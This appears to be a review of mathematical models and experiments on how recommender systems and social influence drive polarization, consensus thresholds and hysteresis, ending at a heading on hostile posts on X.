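Bias in which evidence people accept can increase disagreement, but bias in whom they trust has the opposite effect. In one variant, a person gives more weight to others who seem similar to them, but then accepts whatever those people think. The new opinion is still an average of existing ones, so Dandekar and colleagues conclude that disagreement can only fall, whatever the bias.

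They also apply the idea to three simple recommenders in a world of red and blue books, where a person's opinion is the share of red books they own. Two of the recommenders pick a random book the person owns and recommend a similar one. These two make opinions more extreme only if the person is biased about which recommendations to accept. The third recommends the book with the highest overall relevance score. In a very large catalogue, it recommends only red books to someone whose collection is 51% red, so it polarizes even unbiased people.

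### The resemblance to Twitter

Baumann and colleagues compared their model with Twitter data on abortion, Obamacare and gun control. Each dataset covers a week around an event that drew attention to the topic and contains between 1,838 and 4,828 users. The measure of each user's opinion was the political leaning of the news sites they linked to.

The model reproduces three features of the data. Opinions form two peaks, people mostly follow others with similar leanings, and more active users tend to be more extreme. The third is the most informative because a model with two camps wouldn't obviously produce it. In this model, active people become more extreme because they get more replies.

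But the match between the model and the data is only qualitative. Baumann and colleagues set the reciprocity to 0.65, close to the measured values of 0.61 to 0.69. They didn't estimate K, α or β from the data, and they used different values for different comparisons. Activity in the model is how often a person contacts others, while in the data it is the share of a user's tweets that link to rated news sites.

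The data also do not test the threshold. All three topics were chosen because they were controversial, so the model would not predict consensus on any of them. A test would need topics with a wide range of controversialness, measured independently of how divided people are.

Other mechanisms can also produce two camps. Starnini and colleagues review models in which people move away from opinions very different from their own, and others in which they exchange arguments. For example, in the simulations in *Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013), each of 20 people bases their opinion on six arguments and adopts new ones from others. People who already agree give one another more arguments for the same side, so two opposed camps can form if homophily is strong enough. In a later version that Starnini and colleagues describe, people are less likely to accept arguments that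 are far from their current opinion. If this bias is strong enough, two camps form without homophily.

If homophily holds the camps apart, a platform could end the split sooner by showing people more contacts from the other side, but this might achieve little if biased processing of arguments is enough to create the camps. A two-peaked distribution of opinions is compatible with both explanations, so observing one isn't enough to tell which applies.

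*Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) uses a bounded confidence model to compare recommendations based on content with recommendations based on existing links. Both eventually lead to consensus or polarization, but with link-based recommendations, opinions more typically polarize before people's contacts become segregated. To tell which came first on a real platform, researchers would need to follow both opinions and contacts over time, because a single snapshot doesn't show the order.

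## Does personalization create a threshold or move one that is already there?

In Baumann and colleagues' model, peer influence produces a threshold even without a platform, so a recommender could only move it. The voter model gives a cleaner test because any finite, connected population in it eventually becomes unanimous, so if a population with a recommender stays divided forever, the recommender must be the cause.

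*Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information* (De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano, 2022) adds a simple recommender to the voter model. Each of N people holds one of two opinions, plus or minus, and everyone is in contact with everyone else. At each step, one random person updates. With probability 1 − λ, they copy a random other person. With probability λ, they copy a private signal, which represents a personalized feed. The signal is equally likely to be plus or minus at first. Each time the person updates, this multiplies by 1 + δ the odds that the signal matches their current opinion, even if that opinion hasn't changed.

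The signal therefore depends on a person's whole history. Here, a person's record means the number of updates that left them at plus, less the number that left them at minus. With δ = 0.01, a record of 70 makes a plus signal twice as likely as a minus signal, and a record of 300 makes it about 20 times as likely.

### A race between the average and the spread

Whether the population agrees depends on which grows faster, the average record or the spread of individual records around it. Peers and signals both reinforce a shared lean towards plus, so it grows by a factor of about 1 + δ/2 in the time it takes everyone to update once. Only a person's own signal reinforces their deviation from the average, so that deviation grows by a factor of about 1 + λδ/2 over the same time. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, these factors are 1.005 and 1.001. Both are above 1 however weak the personalization is.

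The shared lean grows faster but starts smaller, because chance differences between people mostly cancel out in the average. Quadrupling the population halves the initial lean and leaves the spread unchanged.

The outcome depends on whether the average or the spread first reaches about 1/δ, which is 100 in this example. If the average does, nearly everyone's signal favours the same side, and consensus soon follows. If the spread does, some people have plus signals and others have minus signals.

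Even then, the larger side may win the others over. Suppose a person's signal always favours minus, and let m be the amount by which the share of the population at plus exceeds the share at minus. This person ends up at plus more often than at minus only if m is above λ/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.2, the limit is m = 0.25, or 62.5% of the population at plus. Peers then supply a plus in 0.8 × 62.5% = 50% of the person's updates, just enough to balance the signal. If λ is one half or more, the person won't be at plus more often than at minus even when everyone else is at plus.

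De Marzo and colleagues calculate how large m is when the race ends. For λ below one half, it exceeds the limit, and consensus follows, if the population is smaller than

[(1 − λ)²/λ²] · (δ/2) · (1 + λ/δ)^(1/λ)

At the opposite extreme, where the signal locks on to a person's majority opinion at once, the critical size is (1 − λ)²/λ⁶.

| Chance of copying the signal, λ | Critical size, slow signal (δ = 0.01) | Critical size, instant signal |
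|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 billion | 810,000 |
| 0.2 | 327,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 2,550 | 670 |
| 0.4 | 120 | 88 |

The sizes for the slow signal are lower bounds. Somewhat larger populations can still reach consensus, because people with only mildly contrary records change their opinions first, which raises m and can lead the rest to follow. Because chance affects the race, the share of simulated runs that reach consensus falls gradually as the population grows, which is why De Marzo and colleagues call the change a crossover.

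In simulations with 500 people, a little personalization (a small λ) brought consensus sooner than none, because the signals turned a random walk into a steady pull. At larger λ some runs got stuck before reaching consensus, and at still larger values all of them did. In a stuck population, m must stay below λ/(1 − λ), which limits how lopsided the population can be. At λ = 0.2, the larger camp can have at most 62.5% of the population. De Marzo and colleagues suggest looking for this limit in real communities that have to choose between two options.

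Personalization creates the threshold in this model, because without it every finite population reaches consensus. The critical strength of personalization depends on population size, so the same λ can leave a large population divided but have no lasting effect on a small one.

### More opinions and larger populations

In *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model*, Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano (2022) allowed any number of opinions and mostly studied a signal that repeats the opinion a person has held most often. In simulations with 10,000 people who each started with a different opinion, the population reached consensus at λ = 0.04, sometimes got stuck without reaching consensus at 0.05, and always got stuck at 0.08.

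The threshold falls towards zero as the population grows, for any number of opinions. In a large enough population, even slight personalization therefore prevents consensus. "Large enough" can mean very large, however. When the number of opinions M is small compared with the cube root of the population N, the predicted threshold is about

λ = 2/(M⁵·N)^(1/8)

The threshold is inversely proportional to the eighth root of the population size, so halving it takes 256 times as many people. For 20 opinions, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.055 in a population of a million and 0.018 in one of eight billion. With more opinions, the eighth root becomes a fifth root, and halving the threshold takes 32 times as many people. Simulations broadly confirm both formulas. The theory fails when everyone starts with a different opinion, although the simulated threshold still falls as the population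 grows.

The switch is also sharper in larger populations, where the chance of consensus drops from near 1 to near 0 over a narrower range of λ. Beyond the threshold, however, the number of surviving opinions rises continuously with λ.

### Moving a threshold that already exists

Bounded confidence models have a threshold even without a recommender. In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) started from the Deffuant–Weisbuch version, in which people respond only to opinions within a certain tolerance of their own. They simulated 500 people with opinions initially spread evenly from 0 to 1. Apart from a few stragglers, the population forms two clusters when the tolerance is just below 0.25 and one when it is above 0.3, while between those values the outcome depends on chance.

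They then made like-minded people more likely to meet, as a platform might. The chance of meeting falls with the distance between two people's opinions, by the same formula as in Baumann and colleagues' model of homophily, and γ is the strength of the algorithmic bias. At γ = 1.6, a person is 40 times as likely to meet someone whose opinion is 0.03 away as someone whose opinion is 0.3 away.

This bias moves the threshold towards higher tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.32, the population forms one cluster without bias, one or two at γ = 1.1, and nearly always two at γ = 1.6. At a tolerance of 0.35, second clusters begin to appear around γ = 1.3. Above 0.4, the population forms one cluster at every bias Sîrbu and colleagues tried. A population that starts with a gap in the middle of the opinion range needs more tolerance to agree, and the bias adds to this effect.

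Bias also delays agreement where it doesn't prevent it. At a tolerance of 0.4, the time to settle grows roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so it is about 50 times as long at γ = 1.6 as at γ = 1. The delay has no threshold. It occurs because people mostly meet others who already agree with them, so each meeting changes little. A population on its way to consensus could look permanently divided to anyone watching for a few years.

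Between 100 and 1,000 people, smaller populations split more easily here, probably because their initial opinions leave gaps with nobody in the middle to bridge them. In the voter model, larger populations split more easily because the common lean that chance gives them is too weak to prevent it. These models therefore don't support a general claim that bigger platforms polarize more.

A platform can also create a bounded confidence threshold among people who would listen to anyone. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) models users who average every opinion they see, however different from their own. If the platform shows everyone to everyone, they agree after one step. If it shows each user only people whose opinions are within a cut-off distance of their own, the equations become those of the Hegselmann–Krause model, with the platform's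 cut-off in place of the users' tolerance. Chen and colleagues prove that opinions eventually stop changing and that the cut-off limits the number of clusters. For a single issue on a scale from 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0.2 allows at most five clusters, because they have to be more than 0.2 apart.

So the same mathematics supports either answer. The recommender moves an existing threshold if people already ignore views far from their own, and creates one if they would otherwise have listened. An observer who saw only the opinion clusters couldn't tell which had happened.

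### Filtering posts from friends

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) simulates 100,000 people on fixed social networks, again with two opinions. An active person posts their opinion to all their friends, then reads a timeline of 20 posts and adopts each opinion with a probability equal to its share of the timeline. The platform selects these posts at random or prioritizes the oldest, the newest, or those that match the reader's current opinion.

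When the population started evenly split, the overall shares stayed near 50% under all four rules. When it started with a 20% minority, only the preference rule changed the shares. Over 500 time steps it cut the minority to between 6% and 9%, depending on the network, with most of the decline in the first 200. Majority members whose timelines contained no minority posts couldn't change their minds, while minority members usually still saw majority posts. But the minority survived even when it started at 1%.

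This looks like a limited, gradual effect, but the experiment couldn't have revealed a threshold in the strength of personalization, because the preference rule was either on or off. The survival of both opinions is also weak evidence about whether consensus is possible. An ordinary voter population takes time proportional to its size to reach consensus, so 100,000 people would still disagree after 500 steps even without personalization.

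The networks had more effect on who ended up next to whom. Where people's friends were mostly friends with one another, like-minded neighbourhoods formed even though the overall shares stayed the same. These neighbourhoods also formed under random selection, so an echo chamber in this model doesn't prove that the feed was personalized. With timelines of only five posts, random selection produced stronger clusters than the preference rule, which sometimes gave extra visibility to a local minority.

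Perra and Rocha also let the platform replace a tenth of the posts with posts supporting one chosen opinion. After 500 steps, nearly the whole population held that opinion, even if only 20% had held it at the start. A tenth was enough because nothing in the voter model with random selection pulls the population back from a shared shift, so the model's loop gain without the replacement posts is 1 and a constant push accumulates. The preference rule, which locks people into their opinions, also slowed the takeover when the platform replaced only one post in 20, because like-minded neighbourhoods partly shielded their members.

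### Editing the network

Platforms also influence who is connected to whom. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, studied suggestions such as "People you may know". Their simulated platform tends to link people who already share many contacts, regardless of their opinions. The network still breaks up into close-knit communities, and opinions polarize without anyone trying to avoid disagreement. When some people move towards the opposing views they encounter and others move away from them, linking people with few contacts in common moderates opinions.

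Bizyaeva and colleagues' threshold depends on who listens to whom, so a link recommender could in principle move it without knowing anyone's opinion. But changing the network can also have a very large effect that is smooth and involves no threshold. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) gives an example.

In Chitra and Musco's model, opinions follow a Friedkin–Johnsen rule with fixed innate opinions. Once opinions have settled, a network administrator changes the strength of people's connections to minimize disagreement between contacts, which Chitra and Musco measure in the same way as Dandekar and colleagues. The administrator has to keep each person's total contact constant and can change the network only up to a set limit. Opinions then settle again, and the two steps repeat.

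Chitra and Musco ran this on networks of 556 Reddit users and 548 Twitter users, whose innate opinions they estimated roughly from the sentiment of posts. Polarization, measured as the total squared distance from the average opinion, rose about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter when the changes could be up to half the size of the original network. Size here is the square root of the summed squares of the connection weights.

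The 700-fold increase in polarization is less alarming than it sounds, because these networks started close to consensus and the administrator undid it. Opinions run from −1 to 1, so polarization has a maximum, and it can grow 700-fold only if it starts below 1/700 of that maximum. The typical Reddit user must therefore have started within 0.04 of the average opinion.

A case with two equal groups shows why that was easy. Give everyone in one group an innate opinion of 1 and everyone in the other an innate opinion of −1, and let each person have k links to the other group. Links within a group connect people who already agree, so they exert no pull, however many there are. The groups settle at

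1/(2k + 1) and −1/(2k + 1)

With ten cross-group links per person, the groups' opinions are at ±0.05, with five at ±0.09, and with one at ±0.33. Since polarization depends on the square of these values, cutting the links from ten to one raises it 49-fold. Chitra and Musco call the starting point a "fragile consensus". Polarization rises steeply as links are removed, but without a jump, and restoring the links restores the agreement. The innate opinions also limit polarization, because even with no cross-group links, nobody moves beyond the opinion they would have held alone.

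On Reddit, the administrator often failed at its task of reducing disagreement. For limits below 0.7, disagreement rose because the administrator treated current opinions as fixed, and people who no longer heard from each other then drifted apart. Retraining that doesn't account for a model's effect on its users can fail in the same way.

A modest change to the administrator's goal largely removed the problem, according to the survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026). The change adds a penalty on the sum of squared link strengths, which discourages the administrator from concentrating a person's contact on a few links. Disagreement was at most 5% higher than with the original goal, so a platform would have given up little by adding the penalty.

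### Which comes first, segregation or polarization?

*Segregation Before Polarization* lets opinions and links change together. It simulates 500 people who each follow about 15 others, with opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1. In each step, people see posts from those they follow and ten recommended posts, and move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion. They may also unfollow someone they disagree with and instead follow someone whose recommended post they agree with. The study covers 1,024 combinations of settings, with 36 runs each.

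Whether opinions polarize before the network segregates depends mainly on how fast people change their minds compared with how fast they change their contacts. With random recommendations and a 2.5% chance of switching a contact per step, opinions polarized first when people moved 5% of the way towards the average in each step. The network segregated first when they moved only 0.5% of the way.

Recommending posts by opinion made early segregation more likely when influence and rewiring happened at similar speeds. In some cases where influence was much faster than rewiring, it made early segregation less likely. Opinion-based recommendations also tended to keep populations that eventually agreed from becoming highly polarized first.

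The recommender mostly affected the path opinions took to their final state. In an idealized calculation, the forces on a person's opinion were nearly the same under random, link-based and opinion-based recommendations, and depended mainly on how opinions were already distributed. But every simulation used a tolerance of 0.45, so the results can't show whether personalization would change the tolerance needed for consensus, as it does in Sîrbu and colleagues' model.

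Reposting also caused a substantial share of the populations that segregated first to end up polarized. Without it, these populations almost always reached consensus, apparently because slow-moving opinions still had time to merge. People who segregated first changed contacts 34% more often when reposting was possible, because someone they agreed with could pass on a post they disagreed with.

### What the answers depend on

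*Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* cites Mäs and Bischofberger's finding that whether personalization promotes polarization depends largely on the model of opinion change. Whether personalization creates a threshold also depends largely on that model.

| Model | Without personalization | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues; Iannelli and colleagues | Consensus in any finite population | Creates a threshold that depends on population size |
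| Chen and colleagues | Immediate consensus | Creates a threshold through the platform's cut-off |
| Sîrbu and colleagues | Consensus above a certain tolerance | Raises the tolerance needed and slows agreement |
| Perra and Rocha | Steady shares over the period simulated | Shrinks a minority; strength not varied |
| Chitra and Musco | Small, lasting differences | Increases them steeply but smoothly in the two-group case |
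| *Segregation Before Polarization* | Consensus or polarization | Changes the route; tolerance not varied |

The personalized voter models and the main results of Sîrbu and colleagues assume full mixing, meaning that anyone can meet anyone. Sîrbu and colleagues also tried networks with a few highly connected people. The results stayed the same when each person added to the network came with five links, but more opinion clusters formed when each came with only one. Nobody has shown that the critical population sizes in the voter model still exist on a realistic network, and De Marzo and colleagues list this as an open question. Local clusters in the network could make a lasting split easier, as they do for minority opinions in Perra and Rocha's model.

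Infinite memory matters more for the voter result. A click from ten years ago counts as much as one from today. If a record instead lost a fraction f of its value at each update, individual deviations would grow only if f were below λδ/2, and a shared lean only if f were below δ/2. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, those limits are 0.001 and 0.005. At f = 0.002, a shared lean would still grow but individual deviations would fade, and about 99% of people would end up on the same side whatever the population size, so there would be no critical size. Faster learning could sustain a split with a shorter memory, so the result depends on how quickly the platform learns relative to how quickly its records fade.

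Iannelli and colleagues find a threshold with many opinions, so having only two is not essential. But the opinions in their model are still labels that people copy whole, so no one can move partway toward another person's view.

The most important assumption may be how the signal depends on a person's history. Someone who was at plus after 600 of 1,000 updates gets a plus signal 88% of the time when δ = 0.01, so the feed exaggerates their leaning. If the signal matched their history, it would be plus 60% of the time. Each person's long-run share of plus would then drift towards the population's average for any λ below 1, and the lasting split would disappear. Wu and colleagues' platform, which reflects opinions accurately, also makes people more alike. It would therefore help to know whether someone who clicks on one side 60% of the time in a real feed gets 60% or 90% of their posts from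 that side.

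## When is the change sudden and hard to undo?

A model can cross a threshold without a jump if the new outcomes branch off gradually from the old one, as they do in the saturating loop. A jump requires a second stable outcome that is some distance from the first and exists while the first is still stable.

The loop gain must make disturbances shrink near both outcomes and grow somewhere in between. An unstable balance point in that stretch separates the starting opinions that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other. If a parameter change makes one stable outcome vanish in a fold, anyone who had settled there moves all the way to the other.

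### A message that is too far away

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, describe a fold that a platform can cause by pushing too hard. Opinions x run from −1 to 1, and the platform wants everyone to reach 1. It sends everyone the same recommendation u, a stance between 0 and 1. In each round, a person's opinion becomes

new x = a·(average opinion of contacts) + (1 − a)·u·exp(−α(u − x)²)

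where a is the weight of social contact. The sensitivity α determines how steeply people discount a recommendation that is far from their own view. With α = 4, a recommendation that matches a person's opinion has its full weight, one that is 0.5 away has 37% of it, and one that is 0.9 away has 4%.

If everyone in the audience starts with the same opinion, contact changes nothing, and opinions settle where x equals u·exp(−α(u − x)²). One solution is always x = u, where people adopt the recommended stance. With α = 4, this is the only solution until u reaches about 0.78, when a second stable outcome appears much lower, at x = 0.22.

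| Recommendation u | Starting opinion needed to end at u | Where the rest end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | any | none |
| 0.80 | above 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.85 | above 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | above 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | above 0.70 | 0.02 |

A neutral audience therefore ends at 0.70 if the platform recommends 0.70, but at 0.05 if it recommends 0.90. The stronger message initially pulls a neutral person only about a third as strongly as the milder one, because a message loses weight with distance. The milder message moves people slightly closer to it, which gives it more weight in the next round. An audience that starts at 0.50 moves backwards when it receives 0.90. Once an audience is stuck, increasing u further makes the outcome worse for the platform.

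The platform can move a stuck audience by lowering u to 0.70, waiting until opinions pass 0.55, and then raising u back to 0.90. Opinions then follow the recommendation to 0.90. This is hysteresis, because the same recommendation of 0.90 led to an opinion of 0.05 before u was lowered.

The fold occurs at u = 1.57/√α, so the threshold is lower for people who discount distant views more steeply. With α = 10, it is about 0.50. Grünter and colleagues state that the threshold lies on the scale whenever α is above 2, but for α between 2 and about 2.46, the formula puts it above 1, where no recommendation can reach it.

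Tailoring the message to each person removes the trap. The recommendation with the strongest pull is 0.35 for a neutral person and 0.68 for someone at 0.50, and it stays ahead of the person's opinion as that opinion shifts. Grünter and colleagues prove that always recommending this content brings everyone to 1, the opinion the platform is promoting, from any starting point. But the platform has to know how receptive people are. If it assumes α = 3 when the true value is 7, its recommendations are too far ahead of people's opinions, and a uniform audience stalls at about 0.57.

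The fold depends on a debatable assumption about what happens when people reject a message. In the equation, a rejected recommendation enters the average as a value close to zero, so it pulls the person towards neutral. If people kept their opinion whenever they rejected a message, they would approach u from any starting point, and there would be no second outcome. In the single-reader model, a similar assumption about ignored headlines changed where the threshold was, but here the assumption determines whether a threshold exists. Grünter and colleagues illustrate their results with a simulated network of 20 people and don't compare the model with data.

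### When the cause goes away

Hysteresis also occurs when an outside campaign pushes against a group whose members reinforce one another. Gajewski, Sienkiewicz and Hołyst (2021), in *Transitions between polarisation and radicalisation in a temporal bi-layer echo chambers model*, add a constant push B to the model of Baumann and colleagues. In the averaged version, with G for the maximum influence of the group,

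rate of change of x = −x + G·tanh(αx) + B

Here α is how controversial the topic is. G·α is the ratio of the group's push to the pull towards neutral, and it serves as the loop gain. If G·α is below 1, each B has only one outcome and there is no hysteresis.

In their example, G is 0.306 and the gain is 2. A group that has settled on the plus side stays there until the push towards minus exceeds 0.0815, about 27% of the group's maximum influence. The average opinion then falls from 0.13 to −0.38. Removing that push doesn't bring the group back. Reversing the change takes a push of 0.0815 towards plus, so the gap between the two thresholds is 0.163. With the same G and a gain of 1.1, the gap would be only about 0.011. The group would then be just past the threshold for forming an opinion, and much easier to turn around than at a gain of 2.

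Gajewski and colleagues find a more hopeful version of the same effect when two opposed groups influence each other. If the gain within each group is 2, the groups merge once the attraction between them reaches about 32% of the attraction within them. They then stay together until they repel each other with the same relative strength. However, both groups end up on the same side rather than at neutral.

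A population can also get stuck without any change of opinion. Banisch, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *The social dilemma of online segregation*, simulate users with fixed opinions who choose between platforms and learn from experience which ones they enjoy. The parameter μ is their taste for diversity. A user's reward is

(1 − μ)·approval + μ·diversity

Approval is 1 if everyone on the platform agrees with the user and −1 if everyone disagrees. Diversity is 1 for an even mix of opinions and 0 if all opinions are the same.

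At μ = 0.7, users get 0.7 on a mixed platform and 0.3 on a one-sided platform of their own camp, so everyone would prefer a mixed platform. But a user who moves alone to the other camp's platform gets −0.3, so nobody has a reason to move first.

Banisch and colleagues started simulations in each state at many values of μ, with 1,000 users and five platforms. Segregation lasted up to a μ of about 0.76, while an established mixed platform survived down to about 0.60. A simplified set of equations gave limits of 0.79 and 0.64. Both ranges are about 0.15 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, and within them the users' history or chance determines which state they are in. When users chose platforms more randomly, segregation broke up at a lower μ.

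Opening a new platform without an established audience lowered the μ needed to escape the trap by about 0.1. Adding a reward of 0.05 for whichever side was in the minority there lowered it by roughly another 0.08. When the reward stopped after 200 rounds, 0.05 of that further reduction remained. Hysteresis helps here because a temporary incentive can start a mixed platform that then sustains itself.

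In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) find a wider gap in a simulated legislature. It has two parties of 50 members, who hold positions on ten issues, and the parties do not differ at the start. Members move towards colleagues who are similar enough to them and away from those who are too different. Similarity depends on both party and issues, and a parameter for the strength of party identity sets how much party counts. A second parameter, intolerance, sets how small a difference is enough to repel members.

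Macy and colleagues raised party identity until the parties split, then started from a split legislature and lowered it. With an intolerance of 0.1, the parties came back together only when party identity was far below the value that had divided them. With an intolerance of 0.3, they stayed divided even when party identity was zero, its minimum. The paper plots the thresholds for splitting and reuniting as curves and doesn't list their values.

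This is because party identity stops mattering once two members of opposite parties disagree completely on all ten issues. They are then at the maximum distance from each other, however much weight party has. Lowering intolerance instead of party identity gave similar loops. When party identity was stronger, these loops were narrower, but recovery required an intolerance closer to zero.

Macy and colleagues also tested whether a shared threat, such as a pandemic, could reunite the parties. They added an eleventh issue on which everyone initially agreed. The new issue nearly always reversed the polarization if it had enough weight, and almost never did if it had too little. At intermediate weights, the result depended on how polarized the legislature already was. With intolerance and party identity both at 0.5 and the new issue's weight at 0.45, recovery and failure were equally likely at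 a certain level of polarization. In the failed runs, members came to disagree about the threat as well.

This is the starkest result for hysteresis in these models, but it depends on repulsion between people who disagree. Macy and colleagues don't claim that the model predicts real events. They haven't calibrated it, and they warn that it may not apply to voters or the media.

Lowering a parameter does not always undo the effect of raising it. In *Adaptive network approach for emergence of societal bubbles*, Maia, Ferreira and Martins (2020) simulate people who drop contacts whose opinions differ from theirs by more than a set tolerance and look for more similar ones. The researchers raised the tolerance from near zero in small steps, then lowered it again. Separate communities became better connected and reached consensus as the tolerance rose, but the network did not break up as before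 when the tolerance fell.

Maia and colleagues conclude that reversing a trend towards radicalization would not restore a less fragmented society. Their loop shows the opposite case, where the connected network persists after its cause is gone. They don't give a size for the gap, but it exists because once two people hold exactly the same opinion, no tolerance is low enough to separate them, and nothing in the model creates new disagreement. If people had fixed anchors or occasionally changed their minds at random, the consensus would be easier to break.

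A model can also have a threshold without a gap. *The nonlinear feedback dynamics of asymmetric political polarization* (Leonard, Lipsitz and colleagues, 2021) applies the saturating loop to the average positions of the two parties in the US Congress. The parameter is self-reinforcement, meaning how strongly a party's position drives its own further movement, and swings in public opinion raise or lower it. In the paper's simulation, the Republicans' self-reinforcement passes the threshold of 1 after they won the House in 1994, while the Democrats' is still below 1 but rising.

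In Leonard and colleagues' equation, the split at the threshold is continuous, and lowering self-reinforcement takes a party back along the same curve. For self-reinforcement itself, the equation therefore doesn't support their statement that processes past such a threshold become "difficult if not impossible to reverse". The simulation they compare with voting records includes a constant bias of 0.1 for each party, which smooths out the threshold. With this bias, a party settles at 0.58 when self-reinforcement is 0.9, at 0.71 when it is 1, and at 0.81 when it is 1.1. Reversal could still be hard in practice if public opinion never swings back for long enough, and they leave the effect of a sustained swing to future research.

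### Slower recovery and larger swings

Some of these jumps should be preceded by warning signs. As a stable outcome approaches a fold, the loop gain there rises towards 1, so each disturbance takes longer to fade. Random disturbances therefore overlap more and cause larger swings around the stable outcome. In the model of Gajewski and colleagues, with G = 0.306 and a gain of 2, the recovery rate for a group on the plus side falls as the push towards minus increases.

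| Push towards minus | Average opinion | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | Relative size of random swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.08 | 0.15 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.0815 | jumps to −0.38 | – | – |

Most of the slowing in recovery happens in the last few percent before the jump, so the warning comes late. At a push of 0.07, 86% of the way to the jump, recovery takes only twice as long as at the start.

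Slow recovery also occurs before a continuous split and in a linear loop that has a gain of 0.99 and never crosses a threshold. It is a sign that the gain is close to 1, but not that the coming change will be sudden or hard to undo.

Some folds give no warning to anyone watching the current outcome. In the model of Grünter and colleagues, an audience that has adopted the recommendation recovers from disturbances equally fast at every value of u. If a platform raises u from 0.70 to 0.90, a neutral audience would now get stuck, but nothing about the existing audience reveals this. Recovery slows only in the other outcome, where the audience is stuck. With a = 0.5, a stuck audience recovers halfway from a disturbance in less than two rounds at u = 0.90, but takes about 18 rounds when u falls to 0.785, just before it gets free.

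Noise can cause a jump while every parameter stays constant. *Metastability and phase transition in a social network model with multiple opinions* (Penafiel and Laxa, 2026) models people who feel social pressure to repeat the opinions they hear. When the pressure has a strong effect, the group quickly reaches consensus on one opinion, stays there for a long time and then abruptly switches to another. Penafiel and Laxa prove that the waiting time before a switch approaches an exponential distribution as the effect gets stronger. Under that distribution, the chance that a consensus ends in the next day doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. Since nothing weakens before the switch, there is no gradual slowing to detect.

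Chance can also determine the outcome before the system reaches a stable state that could be monitored. In one run by Banisch and colleagues at μ = 0.7, two mixed platforms competed for about 150 rounds and then drifted to opposite sides. In another run with the same settings, one mixed platform took over.

Larger swings are also hard to use as a warning sign, but for a different reason. In simulations by Maia and colleagues, variability peaks near the tolerance of about 0.10 at which consensus gives way to polarization. They measured that variability across hundreds of separate simulated populations, but a real platform has only one history to measure.

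Data that change slowly cause errors in both directions. In the model of Grünter and colleagues, a neutral audience reaches 0.60 in 16 rounds when u is 0.70, but needs about 100 rounds when u is 0.78, just below the fold. It spends most of those 100 rounds near 0.22, so an observer could easily conclude that it was stuck there, although no second outcome exists until u reaches the fold.

Surveys may also be too infrequent to detect a rising gain. Suppose a loop runs once a week and its gain rises from 0.90 to 0.98. The correlation between consecutive monthly measurements of opinion then rises from about 0.66 to 0.92. With 12 monthly surveys, the standard error of the 0.66 estimate is about 0.22, nearly as large as the increase. If sampling error makes up half of the variation in the survey results, the measured correlation at a gain of 0.98, near the threshold, would be only about 0.46, which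 would wrongly suggest a well-damped loop.

Macy and colleagues argue that records of polarization over time can't show whether it is reversible. A rise looks the same whether or not there is a gap between the thresholds. The difference shows only when someone removes the suspected cause and observes what happens.

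## Do real platforms show drift or tipping points?

Experiments that change people's feeds have mostly found little or no effect on political opinions, and no major experiment has observed a platform crossing a threshold. But nearly all of them changed individual users' feeds for minutes, days or weeks. Such experiments can measure a feed's first effect well but are poorly suited to finding a tipping point.

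### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In one of them, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, and gave some of them a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. GW IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University, reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Despite these large changes, Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

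In a second experiment, with 23,000 Facebook users, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. These users saw far less political news and clicked less, but according to Princeton SPIA (2023), Guess's public policy school, their attitudes and polarization didn't change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about content from politically similar sources.

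These results are strong evidence against the idea that a feed can quickly change somebody's politics. However, most participants had presumably used the algorithmic feed for years, so the experiments tested whether removing it reverses its effects, not whether it had any.

### A copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked and worked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, which covered gun control and the minimum wage, people watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. The recommendations came from YouTube, but Liu and colleagues controlled the mix, so that some people saw three that agreed with the video they had just watched, while others saw two that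 agreed and two that disagreed.

The slanted mix raised the share of own-side videos people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. But after an average of 23 minutes, their opinions had hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the only significant shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment. The experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, so the many null results are informative.

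The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become increasingly extreme. People who watched such a sequence of videos ended up with the same opinions, on average, as people whose videos stayed equally extreme. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's own recommendations were slightly more moderate after an extreme video, so they didn't follow the rabbit-hole pattern.

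These experiments included only a small part of the feedback loop. Each choice affected the next four recommendations, but the system didn't learn from a person's viewing history, and the supply of videos was fixed.

### Hostile posts on X

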